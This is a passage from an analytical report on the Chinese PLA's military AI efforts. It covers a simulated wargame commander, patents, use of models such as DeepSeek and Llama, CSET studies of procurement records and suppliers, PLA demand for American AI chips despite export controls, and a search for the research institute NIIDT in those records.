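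The PLA National Defense University went further towards automating command. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that engineers led by Jia Chenxing, at the university's joint operations college in Shijiazhuang, had built a simulated commander for large computer wargames. Senior officers have little time for such exercises, so the program, which is confined to the laboratory, takes the top command while the engineers run the simulated war repeatedly. They gave it the character of a calm, experienced strategist, which they can change to imitate other kinds of commander. They also limited its memory so that it forgets some of what it has learned, as a person would.

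Of these projects, the simulated commander could most easily influence doctrine, because its builders work at the university that trains the PLA's senior officers and a wargame can test ideas about how to fight. NIIDT's published work on perception, robots and design methods is less closely connected to doctrine. The institute's researchers could improve the components of a system like the simulated commander without having any say in how officers use it.

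### Patents and newer models

Patents should show research moving closer to a product. Haver found PLA patent applications for systems that use generative AI to write reports from open sources, process satellite images, pick out events in text and organise data about them. In December 2024, a research institute of a state-owned defence company applied for a patent on a more ambitious system. It would train a military language model on five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources, and support every stage of intelligence work.

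In her main findings, Haver credits the first group of applications to the PLA as a whole, and the December application came from industry. Those findings therefore give no reason to attribute any of these designs to NIIDT. She does name the institute in her account of ChatBIT.

An inventor can apply for a patent on a design that nobody has built, and the patent office checks whether the idea is new, not whether soldiers would find it useful. Haver did not test the technical claims and warns that developers and sellers have a motive to exaggerate. Recorded Future also has a commercial interest, since its customers pay for warnings about threats, but Haver is open about her uncertainty and grades most of her conclusions as "likely" or "very likely". China also keeps a separate class of secret defence patents, so NIIDT's most important inventions may never appear in a public database.

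The models behind such tools have changed since ChatBIT. Haver lists foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and the international research project BigScience, and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. She judges that the PLA adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. Her evidence that the PLA uses them for intelligence is a contractor's claim to have supplied one. Procurement records can help to check such claims.

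State arms companies were also testing Meta's models. Cheung describes an experiment at the aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose the general settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program made quick adjustments during the fight. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Engineers at NORINCO used the same family of models to control simulated troops in training exercises. Such companies also build equipment, so their experiments can reach fighting units more directly than a paper from NIIDT can.

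## What procurement records show about who supplies military AI

The PLA buys some of its AI through public tenders. A unit that wants software, servers or drones can post the details online, invite companies to bid and later announce who won. Unlike papers and patents, these records can show what the PLA is ready to pay for. They are also the most likely place to find NIIDT acting as a buyer or supplier.

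### From request to award

A purchase usually begins with a request for proposal, in which the unit describes what it wants, when it needs the work and which companies may apply. Some units announce beforehand that they intend to buy. After companies bid, the unit publishes an award notice that names the winner and up to three of the bidders and, about three times out of four, gives the price. A unit that thinks only one supplier can do the job may skip the competition and publish a sole-source notice instead.

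Two procurement requests on NUDT's website specify who would own the software, but each withholds other details. A June 2026 request is for an AI teaching system that would mark work, plan lessons and act as a study companion, but it identifies the buyer only as "a certain unit" (某单位). The supplier would keep the rights to its software and algorithms. The school would keep its course material and the recordings of its teachers' faces and voices, and the supplier would need permission to train models on that material or those recordings. A July 2025 request is for teaching and data-analysis software that must run on Chinese hardware and software. The buyer would own all the source code, and the winner would receive the coding standards only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

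Secret purchases do not appear in these records. A company that does well in a public contract may be invited to bid for work that the PLA never advertises. The records are therefore most useful for small purchases and for technology that civilians also use, and least useful for weapons.

### Who wins the contracts

CSET published the largest public study of the award notices in September 2025. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou analysed 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. They counted 3,789 organisations that bid and 1,560 that won at least once. The 2,090 notices that state a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these contracts are a very small part of that spending.

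The team defined "AI-related" broadly. It included drones, simulators, specialised chips and data collection, and treated words such as "software", "data" and "server" in a project title as signs of AI. A language model also classified each notice, and a person settled disagreements between the two methods. Even so, some of the $535.5 million probably paid for fairly ordinary computing.

The PLA published more of these notices over time. Some records from early 2023 are missing, so the fairest comparison is May to December of each year. Notices in those months rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or about 20%, although CSET puts the increase at 16%. Their total value rose only 12.5%, to $183.2 million, which suggests that the average contract became slightly smaller.

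McFaul and his co-authors then examined the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' wins to their parents. They divided these organisations into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, which are companies that do not report state ownership. The first two figures for state-owned enterprises below are calculated from CSET's other numbers.

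| Supplier group | Repeat winners | Contracts | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned enterprises won about a quarter of these contracts but more than 60% of the disclosed contract value. Nontraditional vendors won nearly half the contracts and about a quarter of the value. Research institutions may have earned somewhat more than the table shows, because 36% of their notices omit the price, compared with just over 20% for the other groups.

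CETC, the defence electronics conglomerate, won 90 contracts from 155 bids, more than any other company. One of its institutes in Nanjing, which specialises in command systems, received $5.1 million to build a system for gathering and using large amounts of data. That is about 20 times the average price in the study.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, won 92 contracts through its institutes, but they were worth only $19.8 million. Its Institute of Automation, the organisation behind the wargaming platform Miaosuan, won five of them. One was for algorithms that recognise magnetic anomalies. These could be used to hunt submarines, whose steel hulls slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field.

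The Seven Sons of National Defense together won 114 contracts, 33 of which went to Northwestern Polytechnical University. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for a model that would let a swarm of underwater drones change its mission while keeping formation. Such a model is much closer to a weapon than the basic research universities are better known for.

Among the nontraditional vendors, only iFlytek Digital won as many as 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech and another for a system to support decisions. The company was a subsidiary of iFlytek, one of the government's "AI champions", until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

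Nontraditional vendors can still have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is an example of military-civil fusion. It counts as nontraditional because it does not report state ownership, but its founder had been a senior engineer at an institute of the state aircraft maker AVIC, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

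Some civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated the university "low risk" in its guide to Chinese universities' defence ties.

### What the PLA asks for

Award notices contain little detail about what a product should do, so CSET turned to the requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with a language model and read a large subset themselves, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

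Many of the requests correspond to steps in the kill chain that PLA writers want to shorten. Units wanted software to combine data from satellites, drones and radar, recognise ships and vehicles, and pick out submarines from sonar recordings. Most of the targeting requests were for finding and tracking targets, and only a few were for assessing damage after a strike. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to help with larger decisions, for example by using news and social media to predict political tension or unrest.

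The PLA was surprisingly open about some sensitive subjects in its procurement requests. One described a deepfake system that would let operators replace people's faces and heads in videos, using a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another was for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet. Units also asked for tools to track satellites' orbits, jam communications and recover deleted information from phones. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs, according to a Reuters review of tenders and patents (Taipei Times, 2025).

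Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is testing prototypes, expects some to fail and is trying to attract companies that have not worked for it before. That reading is reasonable, but a small contract can also be for one routine part of a larger project. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which makes it harder to attract new suppliers.

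The CSET team also thinks that the PLA is focusing on American strengths at sea and in space, and that it wants machines to help with decisions partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. The evidence for the focus on sea and space is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. The researchers did not count requests by type, since many were vague or covered several tasks, so this finding is their impression from reading them. They also did not cite individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their examples.

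More recent requests from PLA units are better evidence of the military's interest in DeepSeek's models than the contractor's claim that Haver cited. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, describes several. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek's models and carry out "intelligent attack". That August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. These requests are good evidence of demand, but it is still unknown whether the finished systems worked or whether anyone outside a laboratory uses them.

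### The demand for American chips

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study of the PLA's 2020 purchase records, found that nearly all the AI chips it could identify were American designs. The study also warned that even a nationwide embargo could have serious limitations and might harm American interests. The United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

The requests continued, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which summarises more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a particular chip. Nvidia's A100, which the 2022 rules banned, appears in 177 records. The A800, a version that Nvidia made to comply with those rules and could sell for about a year, appears in 70, and the more powerful H100 in 58. The largest contract was for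 a 474-node computing cluster, which NUDT ordered from the distributor Digital China for about $55 million, more than 200 times the value of the average contract in CSET's study.

WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, chose a title that overstates its evidence. A request for a chip does not prove that the chip was delivered, and the company itself reports failed tenders and shortages. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same records more carefully as showing what the PLA "sought". Some buyers did find willing suppliers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a contract for four A100s that a civilian research body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, awarded between July 2025 and January 2026, more than two and a half years after the ban.

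Nvidia says the quantities are tiny. Its spokesperson John Rizzo told the *New York Times* that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is a good argument that the PLA isn't training leading models on these chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with two Chinese models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two could hold the model and 16 would be plenty for a research group.

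McFaul and Bresnick argue that looser export controls would help the PLA, both directly and through the civilian companies whose models it uses, but acknowledge that they cannot tell how many American chips it has. Many procurement requests now specify Chinese technology, which some private companies are well placed to supply. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a private company that has won military contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. The article suggests that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand. They may also have lost contracts on price or quality.

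### State dominance or a changing system

CSET's figures support two accounts of Chinese military AI, and in one of them the established state groups are still the main suppliers. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and state companies earned most of the money. State companies also face little competition for major weapons, which hardly appear in the public record, so including secret purchases would probably increase their lead.

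In the other account, civilian suppliers are changing the system. More than 70% of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of those had started after 2010. The three groups also won similar shares of the contracts they bid for, between 61% and 63%, which CSET takes as a sign of real competition. This is weak evidence because the study covers only organisations that had won at least twice, and each notice lists no more than three bids.

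Two years of records are also too few to show that these suppliers are a new force. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an earlier CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The two studies' methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but private companies were clearly selling AI to the PLA before 2023.

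The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different kinds of work. State companies seem to build the larger systems, while smaller companies and universities supply software, drones and prototypes. Counting contracts may understate the civilian contribution, because a state company that wins a contract can build its product on a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. A PLA laboratory with a promising idea now has more companies that could turn it into a product, though it would probably still need a state company for a large weapon.

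### Looking for NIIDT

Neither of CSET's recent reports identifies NIIDT or AMS as a buyer, a supplier or a technical sponsor (an organisation that helps write the specifications for another unit's purchase). WireScreen's summary names NUDT, several branches of the PLA and the CMC's equipment department among the buyers, but not AMS. No public notice seems to connect the institute with a particular AI purchase.

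NIIDT was probably not a major supplier. The 11 state-linked organisations among CSET's top 15 suppliers were seven state companies, three of the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so NIIDT's parent, AMS, was not in the top 15. A military institute would normally receive its money and tasks through the chain of command and would have little reason to bid against companies.

The records are much less informative about NIIDT as a buyer. CSET's 2025 study ranks contract winners, so even an institute that placed dozens of orders would not appear in its rankings. Many notices also conceal the buyer, as the request for a teaching system did. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s could belong to AMS, NUDT or one of the services, and McFaul and Bresnick do not identify it. With hundreds of staff, NIIDT almost certainly buys computers and equipment.

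Similarities between NIIDT's research and the PLA's requests do not fill this gap, because the requests cover almost every military use of AI and would overlap with the work of any large AI institute. NIIDT researchers, for example, helped design a pattern that hides cars from detection software, and a later PLA request was for software to recognise camouflaged people. The institute has also worked on swarms since it began, and units now ask for ways to control them. The work of NUDT and several of the Seven Sons would match the requests at least as well.

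Even a close match between NIIDT research and a procurement request would not show that the research influenced the request. The unit's needs may have prompted the research, or both may have followed the CMC's priorities, American programmes or the war in Ukraine. Better evidence of the institute's influence would be a request that specified an NIIDT algorithm, or an award to a company that had licensed one of its patents.
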